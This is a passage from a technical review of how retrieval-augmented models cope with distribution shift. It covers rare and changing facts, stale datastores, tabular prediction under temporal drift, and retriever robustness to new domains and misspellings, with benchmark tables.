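The model had already been trained on all of these images, so new data cannot explain the improvement. This makes the result one of the cleaner ones in the field. The datastore did not come from the test set, but for the shifted test the method used unlabelled test images to decide what to retrieve. It is less clear whether retrieval made the model less brittle. The two gains come from different settings, so they cannot simply be subtracted, but they give no sign that accuracy on the shifted photographs caught up with accuracy on the ordinary ones.

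*Train/Test-Time Adaptation with Retrieval* (Zancato, Achille and colleagues, 2023) introduces T3AR, a method for adapting a deployed classifier in the common case where only a few unlabelled images from the new setting are available. The classifier guesses labels for these images, and T3AR refines the guesses. It then retrieves similar real images from an external pool and adds them to contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related images together and pushes the others apart. The tests included DomainNet-126, where a model has to move between photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. T3AR improved on earlier adaptation methods by up to 8%, with the largest gains when there were few images to adapt to. It had two sources of data resembling the test set, the unlabelled images themselves and the pool images chosen for their similarity to them.

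*Understanding Retrieval-Augmented Task Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Ming and Li, 2024) examines which parts of a retrieval-augmented system matter. Searching a large image collection with a few example images from the target task worked better than searching with the name of a class. A class name can match pictures that fit the word but look quite different from the test images, whereas an example image shows what the target data looks like. Much of retrieval's advantage under shift therefore again depends on having a sample of the new data.

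Ming and Li also found that the retrieved images helped little unless their votes were combined with CLIP's original prediction. Translation depends less on such mixing. kNN-MT works well on its neighbours' votes alone, and adding the network's own distribution makes it more robust when the datastore has nothing relevant. Ming and Li mostly tested fine distinctions between classes that CLIP had seldom seen, such as species or models of aircraft, so their results apply more to unfamiliar classes than to unfamiliar photographs.

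More recent work builds the datastore from the test images as they arrive, instead of using an outside collection. Later methods follow the approach in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024). CLIP classifies each incoming image, and the system stores the vectors of the images it is most confident about, along with their predicted labels. It then classifies later images by comparing them with these stored vectors as well as with the class names. This requires no labelled images or retraining, and the stored images match the shifted data closely because they come from it.

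The main weakness of this approach is that nobody has checked the stored labels, so a shift that causes CLIP to misclassify more images also puts more wrong labels into the datastore. *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that these errors distort the stored representation of a class and make the lookup very sensitive to outliers. It proposes modelling how the images of each class are distributed, so that single stored examples count for less. *COSMIC* (2025) also treats stored labels as unreliable, and compares images by several kinds of vectors at once. Both papers report better accuracy than earlier methods that store test images.

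## Does retrieval help with rare facts and with data that change over time?

A model that performs well in a domain may still lack a particular fact, because its training text hardly mentioned the fact or because the fact has changed since. Retrieval works well for rare facts when the retriever finds the right document, and for changed facts when someone keeps the datastore current. On tables of business records, however, models that retrieve old rows have often done worse than models that don't.

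### Rare facts

Almost all subjects are rare in a model's training data. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of what models learn in training, groups the subjects of Wikipedia articles by how many links point to them, and 99.7% fall outside the most-linked group.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, to measure how a model's knowledge varies with the popularity of the subject. They took facts of 16 types from the public database Wikidata, such as who directed a film or where someone was born, and turned each into a question with a fixed template. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They tested ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families.

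Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19%, GPT-Neo 16%, and a 6-billion-parameter model 15%. The extra knowledge in larger models was mostly about well-known subjects. Even the low scores somewhat overstate what the models know, because some answers can be guessed. A person's name may suggest their nationality, for example, and "red" is a plausible answer to many questions about colour.

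Mallen and colleagues added one paragraph of Wikipedia to the prompt, chosen by either BM25 or Contriever, a neural retriever. With Contriever, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo beat GPT-3 used without retrieval. Retrieval also raised GPT-3's own accuracy by 7 points. The gains came from questions about less popular subjects, while on popular ones GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with Contriever | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
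|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

The no-degradation rate here is 90%, meaning that retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 10% of the questions. Those are 29% of the questions that GPT-3 could answer by itself. In most of these cases, the retriever had fetched a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Such a paragraph does harm only when the model would otherwise have been right, so the losses are concentrated on popular subjects, where the model answers more questions correctly by itself.

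### The same pattern in newer models

*ADAM* (2025), a benchmark about people's lives that sorts the people by popularity, is the closest thing to a newer PopQA. Without retrieval, GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 65% for the least known people to over 90% for the best known. Over the same range, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from just over 20% to between 50% and 60%. Retrieval raised most of the commercial models' scores above 95% and narrowed the gap between obscure and famous people without closing it. It also helped Qwen on well-known people, so retrieval doesn't always reduce accuracy on popular subjects.

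A subject's popularity still affects how well models recall facts in 2026, but the effect differs between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested what models can state without retrieval about 600 subjects, divided into three popularity groups by how many statements a reference source holds about each. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the facts in the two lower groups and 47% in the top group, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62% as popularity rose. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% of the facts in every group.

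In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for these failures by distinguishing facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot reach. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could complete it when given the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two in the usual direction and two reversed (from the answer back to the subject).

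GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning before answering. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points in encoding but often more than 25 points in recall. Reasoning let the models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

A strong model can now think for longer instead of searching for a fact that appears in Wikipedia. There was an early sign of this in the PopQA experiments, where Mallen and colleagues also tried GenRead, a method in which the model writes its own background paragraph before answering. GPT-3 gained from it, although not much on rare subjects. The 2026 figures may overstate the recall problem, because a fact counts as unknown if the model fails just one question out of four. Calderon and colleagues also did not test retrieval, so their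 results don't show whether it works better than longer thinking. Longer thinking also can't recover a fact that was never in the training text.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) also found that retrieval hurt performance on well-known subjects, but for a different reason. A model answered 83.7% of questions about famous people and things correctly without passages, and about six points fewer with passages from a clean datastore. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but with them it replied that it lacked the information. When it had passages, its prompt restricted it to answering from the context, and it followed this restriction even when the retriever had not found the answer. The comparison is not strict, because the model necessarily had different instructions when it had no passages. Still, much of the loss seems to come from the prompt,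 which an operator can change.

Retrievers also struggle with rare subjects. *RPDR* (2026) describes how neural retrievers confuse obscure names that differ by a few letters, because they match the common part, such as "John", and ignore the rest. In its PopQA results, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 19.2% on the rarest subjects and 39.1% on frequent ones with Contriever's passages. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, scored 29.1% and 29.2% respectively with BM25. Because the language models differ, the retriever can't account for the whole difference, but Mallen and colleagues also found BM25 better on their least popular subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that retrieval alone does not close the gap for rare subjects unless the retriever can be made to find them.

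### Retrieving only when the model needs it

If retrieval helps on rare subjects and hurts on popular ones, a system can check the subject's popularity before deciding whether to retrieve. Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by page views and set a threshold for each type of fact, choosing the value that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions. The system retrieves only when the subject falls below the threshold; otherwise the model answers without it.

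The best version used Contriever for rare subjects and GenRead for popular ones. It reached 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. As a rough guide to the room for improvement, a perfect choice between GPT-3 alone and GPT-3 with Contriever would get 24 + 17 + 10 = 51% right (see the table above). Models below 10 billion parameters gained little from the rule because they could answer so few questions unaided that the best threshold triggered retrieval nearly every time. GPT-3 with BM25 retrieved for only 40% of the questions, and the rule cut the cost of running it by about half.

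Later experiments confirm that choosing whether to retrieve for each question can improve answers. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compares never retrieving, always retrieving, and an oracle that picks the better answer for each question. On Natural Questions with BM25, a Llama model scored 0.439 without retrieval, 0.329 with it and 0.538 with the oracle, on a measure of answer quality based on whether one text implies another. On another measure, always retrieving was better than never retrieving (0.345 against 0.306). The oracle scored highest on every measure, but it needs both answers before it can choose.

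A real system must decide beforehand whether to retrieve, and researchers have tried many signals besides popularity. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) uses features of the question, such as its type, its complexity and the number of facts a database holds about its subject. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) applies 27 measures of the model's own uncertainty to the decision. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that retrieval is worthwhile when it removes more uncertainty than it adds, but warns that standard measures may miss a conflict between the evidence and the answer.

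The popularity rule can fail on popular topics whose facts change, a weakness that would be hard to detect with PopQA. Wikipedia's page on a country's presidency gets many visits, so under the rule the model would answer from its weights, and its answer would be wrong the week after an election.

### Facts that change

The paper that introduced RAG included a small experiment on facts that change over time. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their trained model who held each office, once with a datastore of Wikipedia from 2016 and once with the 2018 version, and changed nothing else.

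| Datastore | Correct for 2016 | Correct for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the datastore updated the model's answers by two years without retraining. The experiment did not compare the model with one that lacked retrieval, and all its questions followed one template.

In *Few-shot Learning with Retrieval Augmented Language Models*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) introduced Atlas, a retrieval-augmented model, and compared it with T5, a similar network without retrieval. They tested both on fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020. After training on the 2017 answers, Atlas gave the correct 2017 answer about 58% of the time using a 2017 Wikipedia, and T5 about 12%. When a 2020 Wikipedia replaced the 2017 one, with no further training, Atlas gave the correct 2020 answer about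 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for T5.

Data that change over time are one of the clearest cases in which retrieval makes a model less brittle as well as better. But a model that relies heavily on its datastore is only as current as that datastore. Atlas's score fell by about 5 points over three years of change when its datastore was updated. With the 2017 datastore still in place, it scored under 2% on the 2020 answers, lower than the network without retrieval.

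A newer datastore can also lower a benchmark score. The answers in Natural Questions reflect Wikipedia as of about 2018. Atlas scored about 64% on it with a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but about 60% with a December 2021 copy. With the newer copy, some of its answers may have been correct by 2021 but marked wrong because the answer key is fixed.

### Stale datastores and competing versions

Swapping the whole of Wikipedia is a tidy operation that few organisations can imitate. Their collections keep old price lists beside new ones, and web searches return news reports from several years at once. If the datastore holds only the old version, the model will usually repeat it, even where its training was more recent than the datastore and it might have answered correctly alone. (How models handle passages that contradict their parametric knowledge is a question for a later section.)

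If the datastore holds several versions of a fact, the ordinary retrieval score does not rank the newest higher. "Who is the president of Peru?" resembles a sentence about the former president just as closely as one about the current president. Suppose a RAG model retrieves two old passages, each with probability 0.35, and one new passage with probability 0.3, and the reader repeats the name in each passage. The model weights each answer by the passage's retrieval probability, so it assigns 0.7 to the former president and 0.3 to the current one. Adding the new document therefore doesn't correct the answer. Old entries in kNN-LM can outweigh new ones in the same way.

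Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *HoH* to test how outdated passages affect retrieval-augmented models. They compared successive versions of texts to find facts that had changed, wrote questions about those facts, and gave models outdated passages together with current ones. The outdated passages lowered accuracy considerably and led models to give outdated answers even when the current information was also provided.

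The obvious way to sort the versions is by date. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) collected 600 questions, some with answers that change often, and placed search results in the prompt with their dates, the most recent last. This greatly improved the models of the time, but it relies on each result having a date that applies to the fact in question. An article published yesterday may quote a figure from five years ago. Deleting superseded documents is more reliable when someone can identify them, but it also removes answers to questions about the past, such as who governed Peru in 2016.

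### Predicting from old rows in a table

Under temporal shift, retrieval has performed worst in tabular prediction, where a model estimates something like a house price from a row of numbers and categories. The datastore holds the training rows and their labels. It stays fixed during the test, so the stored examples grow older as the test proceeds.

Two neural networks of this kind did very well on earlier benchmarks. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe ModernNCA in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*. It turns each row into a vector and predicts with a weighted average of the neighbours' labels, using the same weights as kNN-LM:

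prediction = [sum of exp(−d_i) · y_i] ÷ [sum of exp(−d_i)]

where y_i is the label of stored row i and d_i its distance from the new row. Unlike in kNN-LM, the training adjusts the vectors so that this average comes out right.

Suppose the three nearest houses lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 and sold for 200,000, 220,000 and 300,000. Their weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14, and the prediction is about 219,000. If all prices have since risen by a tenth, the correct prediction is about 241,000, but the formula still gives 219,000. Because the formula averages stored prices, its prediction can never exceed the highest of them.

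TabR (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2024) is more flexible. For each neighbour, it combines a vector for the label with a correction that depends on how the neighbour differs from the new row. It adds the weighted sum of these to its representation of the new row, and further layers make the prediction. In principle, its prediction can therefore differ from its neighbours' labels.

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) tested both under conditions closer to industrial use. They examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found that at least 53 probably contained changes over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to test for them. Researchers had usually shuffled the rows, so a model could be trained and tested on rows from the same day. TabReD has eight datasets from businesses and competitions, with between 98 and 1,026 features (columns) each. The team trained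 the models on the oldest rows, chose settings on rows from a later period, and tested on the most recent rows. Each result is an average over 15 training runs with different random seeds.

The table compares the two retrieval models with an MLP, a basic neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. The figures for the other datasets are errors, so lower is better.

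| Task | Features | Measure | MLP | TabR | ModernNCA | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales | 296 | AUC | 0.9500 | 0.9487 | 0.9514 | 0.9601 |
| Use of shop offers | 119 | AUC | 0.6015 | 0.5943 | 0.5765 | 0.5763 |
| Loan default | 696 | AUC | 0.8545 | 0.8501 | 0.8531 | 0.8670 |
| House prices | 387 | Error | 0.2508 | 0.2820 | 0.2593 | 0.2419 |
| Cooking time | 195 | Error | 0.4820 | 0.4828 | 0.4825 | 0.4823 |
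| Delivery time | 225 | Error | 0.5504 | 0.5514 | 0.5498 | 0.5468 |
| Driving time | 1,026 | Error | 0.1622 | 0.1639 | 0.1625 | 0.1616 |
| Weather | 98 | Error | 1.5470 | 1.4666 | 1.5062 | 1.4671 |
| Average rank | | | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

Compared with the MLP, TabR did worse on seven of the eight tasks and ModernNCA did worse on five. Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, since the errors on cooking time differ by less than 0.2%, but on house prices TabR's error was 12% higher than the MLP's. TabR's exception was Weather, where it had the second-best result of all 18 methods.

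Rubachev and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that gradual drift may break retrieval's assumption that training rows are useful for predicting test rows. The second concerns the features, which are more numerous than in earlier benchmarks and include noisy and overlapping ones. Retrieval may select the wrong neighbours when distances are computed over hundreds of such columns.

The Weather result is consistent with both explanations, because weather repeats from year to year, so old rows stay relevant, and the dataset also has the fewest features of the eight. The shop offers result points more towards drift, because ModernNCA still fell well behind the MLP with only 119 features. A further experiment also points towards drift. When test rows were drawn at random from the whole period, a version of TabR beat the MLP on cooking time and insurance sales with the same features as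 before. XGBoost's lead over the MLPs was also larger on random test rows, so retrieval models were not the only ones affected by drift.

### How much of the failure is due to retrieval?

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's later test rows and changed only how the earlier rows were divided between training and validation. TabReD uses the latest rows before the test period for validation, which is used to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. When Cai and Ye split the earlier rows at random instead, nearly every method improved.

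They identify two faults in the original division, training lag and validation bias. Training lag is the time between the last training row and the test period. If the data run from January to October and the test covers November and December, holding out September and October for validation leaves the model with no training data newer than August. A retrieval model's datastore also lacks those two months, which are the most relevant. Validation bias arises because the validation rows are closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are, so the chosen settings suit a smaller shift than the one at test time.

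To separate the effects of lag and bias, Cai and Ye varied one at a time for three methods. Removing the lag improved results by 1.62% on average and by 2.19% for ModernNCA, the most of the three. Reducing the bias improved results by 0.59%. About four-fifths of ModernNCA's gain from removing the lag comes from house prices, where its error fell from 0.2836 to 0.2430, as one would expect of a model that averages old prices. Its error hardly changed on most of the other datasets.

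Cai and Ye report that retrieval methods gained most from the random division, but this depends on the average. Their figure leaves out each method's best and worst dataset. In the plain averages the MLP gained 4.3%, ModernNCA 2.5%, TabR 2.0% and XGBoost 1.8%. The MLP's gain owes much to the loan data, on which it had been no better than guessing, so there is a case for leaving out such extremes. The rankings among 11 methods give a more mixed picture (lower is better):

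| Division of the earlier data | MLP | TabR | ModernNCA | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabReD's | 7.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 8.3 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Cai and Ye's | 8.0 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Cai and Ye's, with time features | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The proposed split trains on the latest data and validates on older data. It improves results about as much as a random split, with much less variation between runs. The time features in the last row encode the date as yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles, with an optional trend. These would let a retrieval model prefer neighbours from the same season or day of the week.

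ModernNCA clearly recovers with the better splits, but TabR does so only when it also gets the time features. Both already rank above the MLP in the first row, unlike in the original TabReD results. Cai and Ye had standardised how the methods encode their input columns, which badly hurt the MLP's performance on the loan data. Whether retrieval looks worse than a plain network therefore depends partly on how the features are prepared, apart from any effect of drift.

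The comparison with XGBoost is more informative because XGBoost has no datastore to become outdated. Nearly all of ModernNCA's gain from the random division came from shop offers (9.3%) and house prices (9.0%), and XGBoost gained 7.6% and 7.2% on the same two datasets. Most of the benefit of recent rows is thus common to both kinds of model, and retrieval accounts for perhaps two points on each of those two datasets. The original benchmark made retrieval look more fragile than it is. But ModernNCA was still behind XGBoost on six of the eight datasets under Cai and Ye's own division, so there is also no sign that looking up old rows protects a model against drift.

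Unlike XGBoost, a retrieval model can use new labelled rows as they arrive, without retraining, by adding them to its datastore. Cai and Ye retrained their models for every division, so their results don't show how much of the loss this would recover.

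## How well do retrievers cope with new domains and misspelled queries?

Having the right document in the datastore doesn't help if the retriever fetches a different one. Most retrievers are trained networks, so distribution shift can affect them as well as the reader. On material unlike their training data, retrievers that compare learned vectors have often done no better than keyword search, and on obscure names they have done far worse. Misspellings do the most damage when the misspelled word is a name.

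### Keywords and vectors

In BM25, each word that the question and the passage share contributes its rarity multiplied by a count that levels off:

score = sum over shared words of ln(M ÷ m) · 1.9f ÷ [f + 0.9 · (0.6 + 0.4ℓ)]

M is the number of passages in the datastore, m is the number that contain the word, f is how often the word occurs in this passage, and ℓ is the passage's length relative to the average. (The constants are adjustable, and ln(M ÷ m) slightly simplifies the usual rarity term.)

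If 20 of the 21 million passages in a datastore contain "Furset" and a million contain "born", then for the question "Where was Arve Furset born?" the rarity weights are 13.9 for "Furset" and 3.0 for "born". In a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word counts as 1 and repetition can raise that to at most 1.9, so a single "Furset" outweighs any number of occurrences of "born". The formula works even for a name that nobody has searched for before. It fails when the question and the passage use different words, since a passage containing "born" gets no credit when the question says "birthplace".

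Dense retrievers work like the one in the original RAG model, with separate networks for questions and passages and the inner product of their vectors as the score s. Each training question q comes with a relevant passage p⁺ and several irrelevant passages p⁻, and training minimises

loss = −ln( exp(s(q, p⁺)) ÷ [exp(s(q, p⁺)) + sum of exp(s(q, p⁻))] )

The loss falls as the relevant passage's score rises above the others, so the network learns to associate "birthplace" with "born". But it learns such links only from its training questions and passages. It builds the vector for an unseen name from familiar fragments of that name, and training has not separated this vector from those of similar names.

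### Testing retrievers outside their training domain

*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets, most of which the systems had not trained on. The datasets cover nine tasks, including fact checking, biomedical search and finding duplicate questions. Most of the learned systems had trained on MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Bing's search logs. The exception was DPR, which had trained on four question-answering sets, including Natural Questions. DPR is the type of dense retriever that the original RAG model started from.

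The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. DPR, ANCE and TAS-B are dense retrievers. ColBERT keeps a vector for every token, matches each question token with its closest passage token and adds up the similarity scores. The last system reranks BM25's top 100 results with a network that processes the question and document together.

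| Dataset | BM25 | DPR | ANCE | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 + reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.228 | 0.177 | 0.388 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.413 |
| Natural Questions | 0.329 | 0.474 | 0.446 | 0.463 | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| Finance questions | 0.236 | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.347 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.306 | 0.383 | 0.474 | 0.523 |
| Covid research (TREC-COVID) | 0.656 | 0.332 | 0.654 | 0.481 | 0.677 | 0.757 |
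| Arguments (Touché) | 0.367 | 0.131 | 0.240 | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Average against BM25, 18 datasets | | −47.7% | −7.4% | −2.8% | +2.5% | +11% |

On MS MARCO, TAS-B scored 79% higher than BM25. Across the 18 other datasets it scored 2.8% lower on average, although it beat BM25 on eight of them. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025), a survey, defines a robust retriever as one whose score on unseen data stays within a chosen distance of its ordinary test score. This definition uses the absolute drop in score, which works poorly here because the datasets differ so much in difficulty. Comparing retrievers with BM25 works better, because BM25 has no training data for a new dataset to differ from and its scores roughly indicate how hard each dataset is.

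The systems that compare individual words of the question and document performed best, but they were slower. With a million documents, the reranker took 450 milliseconds per query on a graphics processor, while TAS-B took 14. ColBERT was nearly as slow as the reranker, and its index took up 20 GB, compared with 3 GB for TAS-B and 0.4 GB for BM25.

Part of the dense retrievers' apparent weakness comes from how people label such datasets. Annotators cannot judge every document, so they judge those that existing systems find, and the scoring counts all others as irrelevant. For BioASQ, annotators judged documents found by keyword search. Thakur and colleagues measured the effect on TREC-COVID by judging 980 query-document pairs that had no labels. BM25's score rose only from 0.656 to 0.668, but ANCE's rose from 0.654 to 0.735, which turned a near tie into a clear lead. DPR rose from 0.332 to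 0.445 but remained far behind. TAS-B had a different problem on this dataset, a preference for short documents. The documents it retrieved had a median length of about 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE, and Thakur and colleagues attribute this to TAS-B's training.

TAS-B can also be adapted to a new domain without human labels. In one experiment, a text generator wrote five artificial questions for each document, and the retriever trained on these question-document pairs. Its score rose from 0.481 to 0.619 on TREC-COVID and from 0.314 to 0.347 on technical forum questions, but fell from 0.463 to 0.358 on Natural Questions. Artificial questions seem to help more in specialised collections than in broad ones such as Wikipedia.

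### Names the retriever has not seen

A dense retriever can also fail on Wikipedia, the collection it was trained on. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) turned 24 types of Wikidata facts into short questions, with up to 1,000 per type. They measured how often at least one of the top 20 retrieved passages contained the answer.

| Questions | DPR trained on Natural Questions | DPR trained on four datasets | BM25 |
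|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of [name]? | 77.3% | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| Where was [name] born? | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |
| Who is [name]'s child? | 19.2% | 33.8% | 85.0% |

DPR did well on the most common names but much worse on rare ones, while BM25's results depended less on how common the name was. DPR also did better on names from its training questions than on randomly chosen names.

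Sciavolino and colleagues then tested whether DPR struggled with the names or with the type of question. They trained it further on up to 8,000 birthplace questions whose underlying facts had no words in common with those in the test set. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25, even though every name was new. A retriever can therefore handle unfamiliar names if it has learned what to look for in that type of question.

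Most of the improvement came from the passage vectors. Retraining only the network that encodes passages gave 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for retraining only the question network. A plot of the vectors showed that, before the extra training, passages that answer birthplace questions lay close together, so no question vector could easily pick one out. The repair takes a lot of computation because changing the passage network means encoding the whole datastore again.

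The repair also reduced accuracy on Natural Questions, which fell from 80.1% to 62.8% after the model was trained on birthplaces alone. When the researchers mixed the original questions into the training, accuracy on Natural Questions fell only to 70.8%, but accuracy on birthplaces reached just 52.0%, and the average across all 24 types ended slightly lower than before training.

A system can avoid the problem by relying less on similarity. *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (Shavarani and Sarkar, 2024) identifies the main names in a question and uses them to select documents. This method gave more accurate answers to entity-centric questions than dense and keyword retrieval.

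The BEIR and EntityQuestions scores come from 2021 retrievers and should not be read as estimates for current ones. The difficulty has lasted, though. *RPDR* and *With Argus Eyes*, both from 2026, still report neural retrievers failing on obscure subjects. Liu and colleagues treat unseen documents and unseen queries as the two main cases of distribution shift in retrieval.

### Misspelled, reworded and misheard questions

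BM25 is vulnerable to spelling mistakes. In the Furset example, one wrong letter in the surname removes a word worth 13.9 points. A dense retriever may do better, because its tokenizer splits words into pieces and some pieces may be unaffected by the mistake. For instance, it splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and an extra "d" at the end only adds a third piece.

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, proposed adding misspelled questions to the training data and found that this made both a dense retriever and a reranker much more effective on misspelled queries. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, combined this method with contrastive training that pulls a question's vector towards those of its misspelled versions and away from those of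 other questions.

Each word in the test questions had a 20% chance of being altered, by a random change of letter, a slip to a neighbouring key or a common misspelling. Questions in Natural Questions average about nine words, so a typical one had nearly two errors, which is more than most people make. In a harder test, the errors fell only on phrases, mostly names, that the question shares with the relevant passage. The table shows how often the top 20 passages contained an answer for Natural Questions, and the share of relevant passages found in the top 50 for MS MARCO.

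| Training | Natural Questions, clean | Errors anywhere | Errors in shared phrases | MS MARCO, clean | Errors anywhere | Errors in shared phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2% | 64.0% | 53.4% | 73.5% | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Misspelled questions added | 79.0% | 73.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% | 61.7% | 49.1% |
| Contrastive | 77.4% | 69.3% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 55.1% | 39.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 74.9% | 67.3% | 73.9% | 63.2% | 50.8% |

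Training with both methods recovered about three-quarters of the performance lost to random errors on Natural Questions and about 60% on MS MARCO, without hurting performance on clean questions. It recovered less when the errors fell on shared phrases. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that the rarer a misspelled word was in the training questions, the worse retrieval became. Names vary more between training and test questions than ordinary words do, so misspelling makes the problem with rare names worse.

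Deleting the misspelled words worked nearly as well as their method when the words were unimportant. When the words mattered, even the ordinary retriever did better with the misspelled word than without it, presumably because some pieces of it were still intact.

Later methods try to keep a misspelled question close to the original without confusing it with other questions. In self-teaching, the retriever learns to score passages for a misspelled question as it does for the correctly spelled one. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) also requires misspelled questions to stay distinct from their neighbours, and reports better results on misspelled queries than earlier methods.

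Paraphrase should cause dense retrievers less trouble, since they can learn in training that different words mean the same thing. In a small experiment, Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on "What is the birthplace of [name]?" and tested it on "Where was [name] born?". Accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 73.9% when the training and test wording matched. For questions about headquarters and creators, accuracy was about 4 points lower when the wording changed. These questions are short and regular, so the result is weak evidence of how DPR would handle the long, vague ones that people often type.

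Speech recognition errors differ from typing errors because a recogniser usually outputs correctly spelled words. "Furset", for example, might come out as "first set". A spelling checker would find nothing to correct, and training on swapped letters does not expose the retriever to such mistakes. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022) compares BM25 with two dense retrievers, an ordinary one and one built to resist typing errors. The typo-resistant retriever processes words character by character and uses self-teaching.

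A model that writes its own search queries may correct ordinary typing errors before retrieval. This should help least with obscure names, because the model can't detect a misspelling of a name it hasn't learned.

### From a missed passage to a wrong answer

The PopQA results of Mallen and colleagues give a rough idea of what a missed passage costs. From the shares they report for GPT-3 with Contriever, one can calculate that the model answered about 84% of questions correctly when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, and about 10% when it did not. On the questions where retrieval missed, GPT-3 would have scored about 22% without any paragraph. Some of the gap between 84% and 10% probably arises because facts that are easy to find are also easier to answer, but that cannot explain why the model did worse with the wrong paragraph than with none. (The next section examines how such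 passages mislead the reader.)

Fetching more passages can help when the search is weak, but only if the reader can find the right one among them. With misspelled questions, the ordinary retriever of Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas needed 100 passages to reach 76.1%, slightly less than it achieved with 20 passages on clean questions.

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored retrieval and answers separately on 500 correctly spelled questions. The retriever found the right source for 73% of questions with two passages and 83% with five. The answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, peaked at 0.54 with three passages and fell to 0.43 with five. The reader was a small, older model with a limit of 512 tokens, and the prompt placed the question after the passages, so the question may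 have been cut off in some of the longest prompts. This problem should affect models that accept long prompts less, but the experiment shows that a better retrieval score can accompany worse answers.

Documents can also contain errors, for example from poor scanning. Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back*, introduced GARAG, which searches for small typing errors in a passage that disrupt both the retriever and the reader. Because GARAG looks for the most harmful errors, it measures how badly a system can fail rather than how much ordinary errors reduce its accuracy.

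### A mathematical bound on the risk

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, tried to guarantee a model's performance in advance. Their "generation risk" is any measure of how bad an output is, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the experiments it was 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text. An operator first runs the model on n labelled calibration examples, drawn from the same distribution as the inputs it will meet in use, and calculates the average risk r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is then no higher than

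α = the smaller of h⁻¹(ln(1/δ) ÷ n; r) and B⁻¹(δ/e; n, r)

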